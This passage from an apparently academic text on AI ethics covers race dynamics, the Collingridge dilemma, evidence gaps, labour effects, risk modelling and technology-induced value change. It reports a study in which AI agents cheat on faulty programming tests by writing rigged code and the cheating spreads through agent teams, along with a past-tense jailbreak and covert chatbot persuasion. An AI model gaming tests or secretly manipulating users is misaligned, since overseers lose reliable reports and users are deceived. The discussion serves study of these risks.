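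A version of this argument appears in Bernard Williams's 1973 example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses, it will go to a rival who would pursue the research with far more enthusiasm. A consequentialist will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this ignored the importance of George himself making the weapons. I think the consequentialist has the stronger argument when the danger is to millions of other people, who have little reason to care about George's integrity. But the argument depends on George being right about what would happen if he refused, and that is the weak point when AI companies use it. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The people at risk have reason to be grateful for a careful company if its presence reduces the chance of a catastrophe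 from 10% to 8%, but not if it makes the race faster and raises the chance to 11%. The company is badly placed to judge which is happening.

This reasoning also causes a problem if every company follows it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if three companies all continue, 11% if any one of them drops out, and 1% if they all stop. Each company can truthfully say that it makes the world safer by continuing, but together they expose everyone to nine extra percentage points of risk. So the argument can excuse a single company only if that company also does what it can to get everyone to agree to slow down.

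To some extent Amodei accepts this. The essays propose putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. But Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues instead for pausing research as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resuming (slowly) only if that fails and China seems determined to race. Both positions treat continued development as permissible if someone worse would otherwise develop the technology first. Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether anyone has tried hard enough to avoid that alternative, and about how many years it would take to make AI safe.

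The remaining reply concerns permission. Coxon wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use. Amodei also says society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would allow time for public debate. paddo objects that in the meantime Anthropic still decides its own pace and merely invites evaluators to watch. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but that is the kind of promise a gentle master makes. It may well be sincere, but the company still decides when to keep it.

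A law passed by an elected parliament would be better, because it would make the companies answerable to someone. It wouldn't have everyone's consent, but it doesn't need to, since we let parliaments set speed limits that some pedestrians think are too high. Unlike those pedestrians, though, the girl of ten can't vote, and neither can people in Kenya or Bangladesh when the US Congress decides what American companies may build, although a catastrophe would kill them too. A majority can also be unjust to people who do have a vote, for example by approving a system like the one in which a lower class does all the dangerous work. Democratic permission therefore removes much of the objection to private companies deciding alone, but the people who never got a vote are still owed a reason for being put at risk.

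## Why are AI's effects on society hard to foresee?

A company can't justify to people the risk it exposes them to without knowing roughly what that risk is. Nobody knows this for many of AI's effects on society. More research before release would only partly help, because some effects don't exist until millions of people are using a system.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet tell what it will do to society. By the time they can tell, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma. In 1900, for example, a city could have kept cars off its streets with little trouble, but hardly anyone was worrying about traffic jams or suburbs without shops. By 1970 the effects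 were obvious, but millions of people lived too far from work to manage without a car.

The company with the general-purpose model is in the same position. Before release it can easily change how the model behaves, but it doesn't know what pupils, fraudsters or lonely people will do with it. Two years later it may know, but if a hospital has rebuilt its record-keeping around the model by then, withdrawing it could endanger patients. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy, and after that nobody can recall the model.

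Collingridge recommended careful trial and error rather than forbidding every new technology until someone proves it safe. He advised small steps and designs that people can alter or abandon, so that they learn from their mistakes while the mistakes still do little harm. A single hospital can try out an AI tool this way, but it is much harder with a model that hundreds of millions of people can start using on the same day.

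### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes a modern form of the problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on early evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules and then find them hard to reverse, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

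This adds to Collingridge's version that acting early also has a downside, since a bad rule can be as hard to get rid of as a bad technology. Waiting may not produce the evidence either, because AI changes so quickly that a careful study often describes a model its developer has already replaced.

The same review finds an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Some tests don't measure what their designers intended. A model can do well on multiple-choice questions, for instance, by using shortcuts that wouldn't help it with a real problem.

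### Open-ended uses

A kettle manufacturer can test nearly everything people do with kettles, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, because its users keep inventing new uses. Even the 300 attempts testers needed in the earlier example are only enough if they resemble what users will type. Researchers have got round models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and testers who had only used the present tense could have seen thousands of refusals without discovering the problem.

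Some unexpected effects come from features that look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. People also sometimes become attached to chatbots that they started using for work, an effect that a team testing an office assistant would be unlikely to look for.

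Rare reactions are easy to miss even when testers know what to look for. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people, but a trial with 1,000 volunteers would on average include fewer than one such person. The estimate doesn't show that chatbots make anyone ill, because people who are already unwell may use them more, and there is some evidence that they do. Researchers would have to follow a large number of vulnerable people over time to separate the two explanations, and companies rarely give outsiders the data to do so.

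### People and firms adapt

A model's effects also depend on how people respond to it, most clearly in employment. One estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 40% in emerging economies. These figures are not forecasts of job losses, though many people read them that way.

If AI lets each worker in a call centre handle 25% more calls, the same number of calls needs only 80% of the staff. If the service becomes cheaper and calls rise by 10%, employment falls by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If calls rise by 30%, employment grows by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The software is identical in both cases. The effect on employment depends on how many more calls customers make, which no test of the model would reveal.

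The effect on workers also depends on which tasks the software takes over. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job. Research on automation suggests that automating expert tasks tends to increase employment in an occupation but lower its wages. If software takes over the simple tasks instead, the people who remain need more skill, and pay tends to rise while the number of jobs falls.

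The evidence on AI's effect on jobs was mixed up to the end of 2025. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment. But several others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. On one online platform for freelancers, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's launch, while another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

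The evidence on call centres is even more confusing. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show fewer workers than a year earlier. Yet the Philippines, which does a lot of this work for foreign companies, reports growth. The industry's association there counts 1.68 million full-time staff, an increase of about 4%, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the wider outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million workers, with revenues of $40 billion in 2025.

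Both sets of figures could be correct. The Philippine count includes office work other than answering calls, and employment can shrink worldwide while the remaining work moves to one country. AI may encourage that move. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that something similar is happening to labour, because companies can hire abroad more easily when software reduces the language barrier.

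The good news may not last, however. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that revenue from exported services is still rising but job growth is slowing, and The Straits Times describes entry-level jobs as the weak point. An industry association also has an interest in presenting AI as helpful. The worldwide decline began about a year after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests a link, but employers had other reasons to cut costs in those years, so the decline is not clear proof of harm from AI either. Even with perfect figures, anyone judging whether AI had done harm on balance would have to decide how to compare a job lost in Ohio with a job gained in Manila.

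### Covert persuasion

People can also fear much larger effects from AI than occur in ordinary use. In many experiments, people who were paid to discuss a political topic with a chatbot changed their views considerably. This suggested that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to steer millions of voters.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this fear under more natural conditions. They built a chatbot service, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, some used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight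 weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

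One reason for the small effect is that basic income seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. The secret instructions raised the share of users who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those users had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), five times the measured effect, so a passing remark in a chat about something else evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument.

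The earlier experiments correctly measured how persuasive a chatbot is once a political conversation is under way, but many readers assumed that such conversations would happen. Velez and colleagues discuss the limits of the new result. They picked a topic on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to keep chatting, so ordinary use might produce even less persuasion. However, they deliberately restrained their chatbot, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Even a 1-point effect could decide a close election. And if more people start asking chatbots how to vote, opportunities to persuade voters, which were rare in 2026, will become common.

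### Effects that appear only when systems interact

Testers usually examine one model at a time, but many models now work as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and agents in a team read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly in a team.

The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. It could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code rigged to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw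 only honest work.

In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that persistently cheated in each network. On the first problem, cheating spread from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

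Some agents cheated without being shown a bad example. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A manager could easily write such a sentence without thinking of it as a safety decision.

Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating down to 12%, and none of the agents cheated on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody yet knows how often cheating spreads in a working company. Still, the study disproves the assumption that agents that behave well alone will also behave well as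 a team.

Systems can also interact without communicating. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education, so one fault can cause failures in all of them. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10, and those applicants can't borrow from any of the ten. Each lender's audit would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

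### Slow accumulation

Other effects are hard to see because they grow slowly. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They might not have noticed, since the software was there to help. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If both findings hold more widely, people may gradually become worse at checking AI systems and less inclined to try. But the evidence is thin, and three months is too short to tell whether the doctors' decline would continue, stop or reverse.

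Researchers detect slow changes late because random variation hides them at first. Suppose AI tutors lower pupils' unaided reading scores by 0.3 points a year, on a national test whose average varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers would need about 13 annual tests to have an even chance of detecting the trend, and by then scores would have fallen by 3.6 points. They would still have to show that the tutors caused the decline, rather than phones or school budgets.

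The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many small effects of this kind could add up to a disaster. In the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, a superintelligent system does something decisive. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative picture, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity. If people trust official announcements and engineers can restore the supply by hand, the damage is serious but temporary. The same attack could start a collapse if years of fabricated news have destroyed that trust and engineers have lost the necessary skills through years of automation. Assessors who had looked at the fabricated news and the lost skills separately would not have rated either as catastrophic.

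Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in 2025 about what they call gradual disempowerment:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI may come to do most of what these people do, and do it more cheaply.
3. Competition will then push companies and states to replace people, including companies and states that would rather not.
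4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people lose the power to put pressure on institutions, for example by going on strike.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend influence elsewhere, as when companies that earn money without workers use it to shape the law.

People could permanently lose control of their future in this way without any AI system rebelling or anyone choosing the result. Some governments with large oil revenues illustrate the mechanism. They depend little on their citizens' taxes, and many pay correspondingly little attention to what those citizens want.

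The obvious objection is that societies notice problems and correct them. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed to reduce them. A defender of the accumulative view could reply with leaded petrol. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, but the last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. Correction also depends on someone measuring the problem. Scientists had instruments for measuring ozone, but no one has an equally good instrument for measuring how much influence the public has over its government. (People's standards may also change along the way, so that they no longer regard the loss as a loss.)

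A stronger reply, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that votes, strikes and public debate are how societies correct their mistakes, and gradual disempowerment weakens these. We therefore can't take correction for granted, but it could still work, because these means would also weaken gradually, leaving people many years in which they could still vote and strike. The covert persuasion experiment offers a little evidence for each side. Users noticed the chatbot's bias and became less willing to keep using it, but the differences were slight, and they didn't use it noticeably less during the eight weeks.

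The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which Kasirzadeh contributed, mentions the possibility that losses of individual autonomy accumulate until they cross a threshold and affect all of society. It describes this as highly speculative and notes that researchers have no good methods for detecting such an accumulation.

### Models change faster than studies finish

Velez and colleagues worked very quickly by the standards of social science. Their first participants joined on 22 June 2026, and the paper is dated 25 November. Many important questions take longer to answer. ChatGPT is four years old, so no child has grown up with it yet. Nobody will know how growing up with chatbots affects adults until the 2030s at the earliest, and by then children will be using very different systems.

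AI's capabilities and people's use of it can both change while a study is under way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, within about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person less than 10 minutes to reliably completing some that take about half an hour. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. If a study had begun that December with a comparison group of non-users, many of them could have started using AI by the summer.

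Rules can also go out of date when developers find new methods. The EU's threshold for the most capable models counts only training computation, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when answering. Legislators could not have avoided this problem by waiting unless developers stopped finding new methods.

### What nuclear engineers have and AI assessors lack

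Like AI assessors, nuclear and aviation engineers can't run hundreds of real disasters to see how often they happen, yet they estimate the risks fairly well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed why AI assessors can't simply copy those engineers' methods.

A nuclear engineer can start from an accident, such as a melted reactor core, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the core melts only if a cooling pump and its backup both fail, and each fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. The engineer can calculate this because a reactor has a known set of parts and operators have recorded how often pumps fail.

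Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model can fail, and AI assessors have few past outcomes against which to check a forecast. An insurer can compare its flood model with a century of flood records, but the AI catastrophes that assessors most want to predict haven't happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Aviation has a better reporting system. NASA collects safety reports through a neutral channel, which it created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

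Risk estimates can also be wrong because they treat related events as independent. Suppose a cyberattack has four steps, and a novice using an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). But an AI model that is good enough for one step is probably good enough for the others. If the steps succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, eight times as often. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of data, since a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

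Most of these models also describe a single moment, whereas attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. They cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of and had time to analyse, so the workshop participants suspected that many of the resulting estimates are lower bounds. This matters when a company compares its estimate with a limit on acceptable risk, because it might come in under the limit only because its analysts left things out. (A pessimistic guess about one scenario can still push an estimate too high.)

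Assessors often fill the gaps by asking experts for their best guesses. Few people have expertise in both AI and a field such as biological weapons development, so some researchers have used AI models to simulate experts. The models' answers can resemble those of human experts, but the method is partly circular because it uses AI to estimate the danger of AI.

Risk models can still be useful. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks on a bank at $10 million and another estimates it at $100 million, but both predict that better passwords would reduce the damage more than staff training would. The bank then knows to improve passwords first, although it doesn't know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The workshop concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some cases of people losing control of AI, and left out job losses and bias. Even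 cyberattacks, for which the data are comparatively good, proved very hard to model.

### Which effects can researchers study early?

Researchers can study an AI system's effect before wide release if the effect appears within weeks, in individuals or small groups, and if a similar group can go without the system for comparison. They can test whether a model gives bad medical advice, whether an hour's conversation with it changes people's opinions, and whether doctors who use it lose a skill over three months. They can also study teams of AI agents quite early, because a network of 256 agents is much cheaper to set up than an office with 256 employees. Releasing a model to a few hundred thousand people first would reveal some of the rare reactions that a trial with 1,000 volunteers misses.

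Early signs of AI's effects on employment appear only after AI systems are released. Employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI while total employment did not, so governments could learn of such effects sooner by tracking the hiring of beginners. This might also mislead them, since a fall in junior hiring could be temporary.

Small trials can't show what happens when nearly everyone uses a system. Suppose researchers give 100 of 1,000 job applicants AI help with their cover letters, and those 100 get more interviews because of it. But if all 1,000 get the same help, every letter is good and employers can't use the letters to choose between applicants. They might then rely more on personal contacts, which would leave applicants without connections worse off than before. A larger trial wouldn't show this either if most applicants still went without the help. Early studies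 also can't show how courts, schools or parliaments will respond years later, or how a whole childhood with chatbots affects people.

Researchers learn about effects like these mainly by watching what happens after release, which is morally different from running an experiment. The participants in the persuasion study had agreed to take part, knew that they might encounter persuasive messages, and were paid. The applicants with no connections would be harmed without having agreed to anything, and everyone else would learn from that harm.

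## What if AI changes the values it is judged by?

Even if an assessor could foresee every effect of the company's model, the people who later judge its release may not share the values behind the assessment, because living with the model may change what people care about.

The company can release the cautious version of its model (10 hospital admissions and 4,000 leaks a year) or the plain one (20 admissions and 1,000 leaks). If people today think one admission is as bad as 200 leaks, the cautious version does harm equal to 30 admissions and the plain version 25, so the plain version is better. The company releases the cautious version anyway. Ten years later, people are so used to leaks that they think one admission is as bad as 600 of them. The cautious version now does harm equal to about 17 admissions and the plain version about 22, so the company seems to have chosen well, but only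 by a standard that the leaks themselves changed.

People can also come to condemn what they once approved of. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding technology-induced value change* that sustainability was not yet a major value when engineers designed today's energy systems. Many of those engineers did a good job by the standards of their time.

### When existing standards stop working

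Hopster and Maas call a problem "first-order" if people can deal with it adequately using existing ethical and legal standards. If a company's model leaks a customer's messages, nobody needs to rethink privacy to see what went wrong. A second-order disruption makes the standards themselves doubtful. For example, working out how the existing rules of war apply to a weapon that picks its own targets is a first-order problem. But the disruption is second-order if, as some people argue, nobody is responsible for what such a weapon does and rules that presuppose a responsible person therefore can't apply to it.

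This differs from normative ambiguity, which can exist without any new technology. Here the technology causes the doubt, or makes it much worse.

The same case can look first-order to one person and second-order to another, and a firm that has broken an ordinary rule would often like to believe that its product is too new for the rule to cover. Lawmakers sometimes anticipate this. American copyright law restricts copying by any method "now known or later developed". Where the old rules don't fit, lawmakers can extend them or write new ones, but they then have to decide what the rules are for, which they can't learn from the law alone.

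### How technology, values and law change one another

Ethicists have mostly studied how technology and values affect each other, and legal scholars how technology and law do. Hopster and Maas argue that both groups miss indirect effects, and propose a model with all three. Their main example is privacy:

1. Digital services put pressure on privacy, and the idea of privacy as secrecy lost some of its appeal.
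2. Anyone who looked only at technology and values might have expected privacy to go on fading.
3. In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a directive from 1995 and was meant to protect privacy in a much more connected world.
4. In practice, the GDPR has often protected the "appropriate flow" of information more than secrecy. On this view a doctor may send a patient's records to a hospital, but not to an advertiser.
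5. The law therefore helped to change what Europeans mean by privacy.

The last step is plausible, but Hopster and Maas only sketch the case and don't measure what people meant by privacy before and after 2016. Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to informational self-determination in 1983, so the GDPR may have spread an existing idea more than it created a new one. A comparison with countries that passed no such law would help settle this. The case still gives forecasters a good reason to include the law, since a forecast of steady decline would have missed the GDPR.

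Changes in values can also lead to changes in the law. Copyright law, for example, relies on ideas such as creativity. If anyone can use AI to produce a skilful picture in seconds, people may come to value creativity differently, and legislators may have to reconsider whether copyright should protect human creativity in particular.

### Mechanisms of technomoral change

Researchers call the two-way influence between technology and morality "technomoral change". *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology changes people's moral beliefs and habits, but leaves open whether what is truly right ever changes. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, not findings.

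| Area | Mechanism | How AI might do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | Adding options | Parents can have software read all their child's messages, so parents who don't start to look careless |
| Decisions | Changing the cost of a choice | Translation becomes free, so a hospital has no excuse for forms in only one language |
| Relationships | Enabling new relationships | People confide in chatbots, and their partners wonder whether this is disloyal |
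| Relationships | Changing burdens and expectations | Software drafts replies instantly, so a late reply seems rude |
| Relationships | Shifting the balance of power | Employers can track every keystroke, so workers demand a right not to be watched |
| Perception | Changing information and metaphors | A daily health score makes illness look like a personal failure |

A new option often creates a duty by removing an excuse. When telephones had wires, people who were out of the house couldn't answer. People with mobile phones may have to explain why they didn't.

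The best-known medical example is the mechanical ventilator. It let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs that would otherwise have been lost. Most ethicists decided that doctors could keep people on ventilators for that purpose, preferably with prior consent, and "brain death" became a new way of understanding death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the new concept itself shaped the moral result. This seems right, because a surgeon who takes a brain-dead patient's heart kills the patient unless brain death is death.

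### Who is the author?

AI may disrupt concepts too. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, describe three forms of disruption. In a gap, no suitable concept exists for something new. In an overlap, several concepts partly fit it. In a misalignment, a familiar concept seems to fit but leads people to conclusions they would reject on reflection.

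Authorship could be an example of any of them. Suppose a consultant types one sentence, and the company's model writes a 40-page report that she signs. Her employer will blame her if the report falsely accuses someone of fraud, but her colleagues won't give her much credit if it is brilliant. Hopster and Maas discuss this asymmetry between credit and blame, and warn of an "achievement gap" in jobs where people mainly supervise AI.

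One could call this a gap, because English has no settled word for someone who requests and approves a text without writing it. One could also call it an overlap, because "author", "editor" and "client" each describe part of what she did. It would be a misalignment if everyone still called her the author without hesitation and she won a prize meant to reward skill she never used. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about which form a case takes.

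But the disruption may be smaller than it looks. A newspaper editor who prints a libel is to blame for it, but gets little credit for a reporter's excellent article. This is consistent, because we blame people for failing to check and praise them for skill. Much of the problem might go away if people called the consultant an editor. Hopster and colleagues also note that disruption sometimes leads people to keep a concept. For example, a publisher might respond to AI by insisting more firmly that authors write their own books.

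### Why values are open to disruption

Danaher (2024), in *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption*, argues that values are never fully settled, even before a new technology arrives. People understand each value in several ways, and they have to rank it against others. Ten values allow 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, although nearly all of them may be rankings no society would adopt.

Technology can disturb this arrangement by making one version of a value easier to achieve. Danaher's example is equality. Some studies suggest that generative AI helps less skilled workers most, which would make equality of opportunity easier to achieve. But if AI later replaces most workers, there will be few good jobs to compete for, and people might care more about equal outcomes. Technology can also change how people rank values. If fabricated videos make the truth hard to find, people may put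 loyalty to their own side above truth. Danaher describes these examples as somewhat speculative, though supported by some evidence.

van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, explain how such a change might come about. They follow the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey in treating values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. A technology creates a situation that feels wrong before anyone can identify the problem. People try out the values they already have, and if these don't deal with the situation, they reinterpret them or develop new ones.

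In 2013, for example, Google introduced Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. Google understood privacy as users' control over their own information. But people near a wearer had no such control and couldn't tell whether the camera was on, so they began to discuss other kinds of privacy, such as being left alone in a public place. Van de Poel and Kudina call this "value dynamism" if the new interpretation applies only to that case, and "value adaptation" if it spreads to others. They call the arrival of a new value, such as sustainability, "value emergence." Van de Poel suggests explainability as an example for AI, because people began to demand it when nobody could see how machine-learning systems reached their decisions.

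This account faces a difficulty because a situation can stop feeling wrong either when people solve the problem or when they get used to it. Van de Poel and Kudina hold that success depends largely on the outside world and not only on how people feel, but an assessor would still need a way to tell which has happened.

### Do deep values change much?

Some social scientists would say that all this exaggerates how much values change. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) summarises their work. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identifies ten basic values that he considers universal. In his theory, people can rank these values differently but can't acquire new ones. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people's values form mainly before adulthood and change little afterwards. Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures, thought that cultural values take 50 to 100 years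 to change unless something extreme happens.

If they are right, many supposed changes are old values applied to new facts. Sustainability might just be concern for nature and for one's grandchildren, plus better knowledge of pollution. Van de Poel and Kudina give the "right to be forgotten" as an example of value adaptation. It lets Europeans have some old information about themselves removed from the internet. They concede that it had precedents, including a 1974 British law that let some criminals' convictions be ignored after a period of rehabilitation.

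Even the contraceptive pill, a standard example of technomoral change, is not a clear case, because it helped to change public morality partly by letting people follow values they already had. When it reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, strict sexual morality was still the social norm, but there are signs that people's personal values had already begun to shift. Doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives that often failed, but the pill was reliable enough to win them over, and women could take it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it.

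However, van de Poel cites studies that found changes in values after the 2008 financial crisis and among Ethiopian children who were given laptops. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety became more important to people relative to privacy and democracy, though this later partly reversed.

The sceptics give good reasons to doubt that AI will create many entirely new values. But their theories allow for changes in how people rank their values, which are enough to cause the assessor's problem. In the example of the leaks, people kept the same values but came to care less about privacy relative to health, and that reversed the verdict. If values form mainly in childhood, AI may have its greatest effect on the values of children who grow up with it.

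### Whose values should count?

The simplest answer is that assessors should judge AI by present values. People can state and debate these values now and hold a company to them, so the company can't excuse a harm by promising that everyone will get used to it. But present values can be badly wrong. Most Western countries once punished homosexuality, and a machine built in 1950 to apply the values of its time indefinitely would still be enforcing that mistake.

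Assessors could instead try to predict future values. Later generations may judge better than we do because they will have experience that we lack. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that new information or experience can justify changing them. But future values depend on what we do now. Suppose that most people in 2046 will be glad of whichever choice the company makes about releasing a companion chatbot. Predicting their values then can't help the company choose. Worse, a powerful company could shape people's values so that they judge it favorably.

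The third answer is to give weight to later values only if people reach them by a process they could endorse. This explains why values formed by experience should count and values formed by conditioning shouldn't. Its serious limitation is that the process takes years and the company has to decide now. In practice, the company has to weigh the harms by present values, avoid manipulating people into different ones, and leave them able to change its decision later.

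### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens a series of essays on the "value change problem" with the claim that human values are malleable. The series later distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes by how they come about, not by which values people end up with.

Two women could both stop caring much about the privacy of their medical records, but for different reasons. The first joins a research project that explains how it uses her data. She sees it lead to better treatment, and she can withdraw whenever she likes. The second uses an app that hides its privacy settings and keeps prompting her whenever she refuses to share something. After a year she gives in, and after another she no longer minds. The women now have the same view of privacy, but only the first reached it through her own judgment.

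The important differences are that the first woman had accurate information, directed the change herself and could have stopped it. Manipulation doesn't meet these conditions, even if it has little effect. A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to argue against its customers' political views would wrong them even if the average opinion moved by only one percentage point. Many cases lie in between. A video service that recommends one film after another praising home surveillance doesn't deceive the viewer, but it aims to keep her watching rather than to help her form a considered view.

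People's approval afterwards isn't enough to justify a change in their values, since members of a cult also approve of how the cult changed them. A better test is whether people would accept the method beforehand, knowing how it works, and still accept it afterwards when free to hear criticism. This test doesn't fit parenting, because parents shape their children's values long before the children can agree to anything, and we don't usually call that manipulation. This seems acceptable because good parents raise children who can later question what they were taught.

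Laws also change people's values without each person's consent. The GDPR may have changed how Europeans think about privacy, but it followed a public debate and a vote, and legislators can amend it. A company that changes privacy settings overnight can't offer a similar justification.

Lock-in is wrong for the opposite reason, because it prevents legitimate changes. Suppose an employer's CV sorter rejects everyone with a three-year break from work. A human recruiter might occasionally interview such a person, learn that he spent the time caring for his dying mother, and realise that this had made him unusually patient and reliable. She might then change her idea of a good candidate. With the sorter, nobody meets him, so the employer never gets evidence that its standard is bad. As such software makes more decisions, an organisation can lose many chances to learn that it values the wrong things.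 Van de Poel recommends flexible designs for this reason, and they would also ease the Collingridge dilemma.

Honesty and self-direction are themselves present values, so AI could change them too. Every test of legitimacy relies on some values, but a process that lets people criticise its rules is much easier to correct than one that doesn't.

### Technomoral scenarios

An assessor who can't predict future values can still explore how they might change. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) developed a method for this, using a future pill against obesity as their example. They observe that debates about new technologies follow familiar patterns of argument, which they call a "grammar". A writer can apply these patterns to a technology that doesn't exist yet to imagine what controversies it might cause and how morality might change as a result. The aim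 is to help the public discuss whether it wants the technology.

A scenario about companion chatbots in care homes might go as follows:

1. *Describe present morality.* Adults think they should visit their elderly parents, and feel guilty when they don't.
2. *Introduce the technology and imagine the argument.* Supporters say that lonely residents gain and nobody has to take part. Opponents say that families will stop coming. Supporters reply that people once said the same about television.
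3. *Choose a driver,* meaning a development that could go either way and would greatly affect the result. Here it is whether residents come to prefer the chatbot to visitors.
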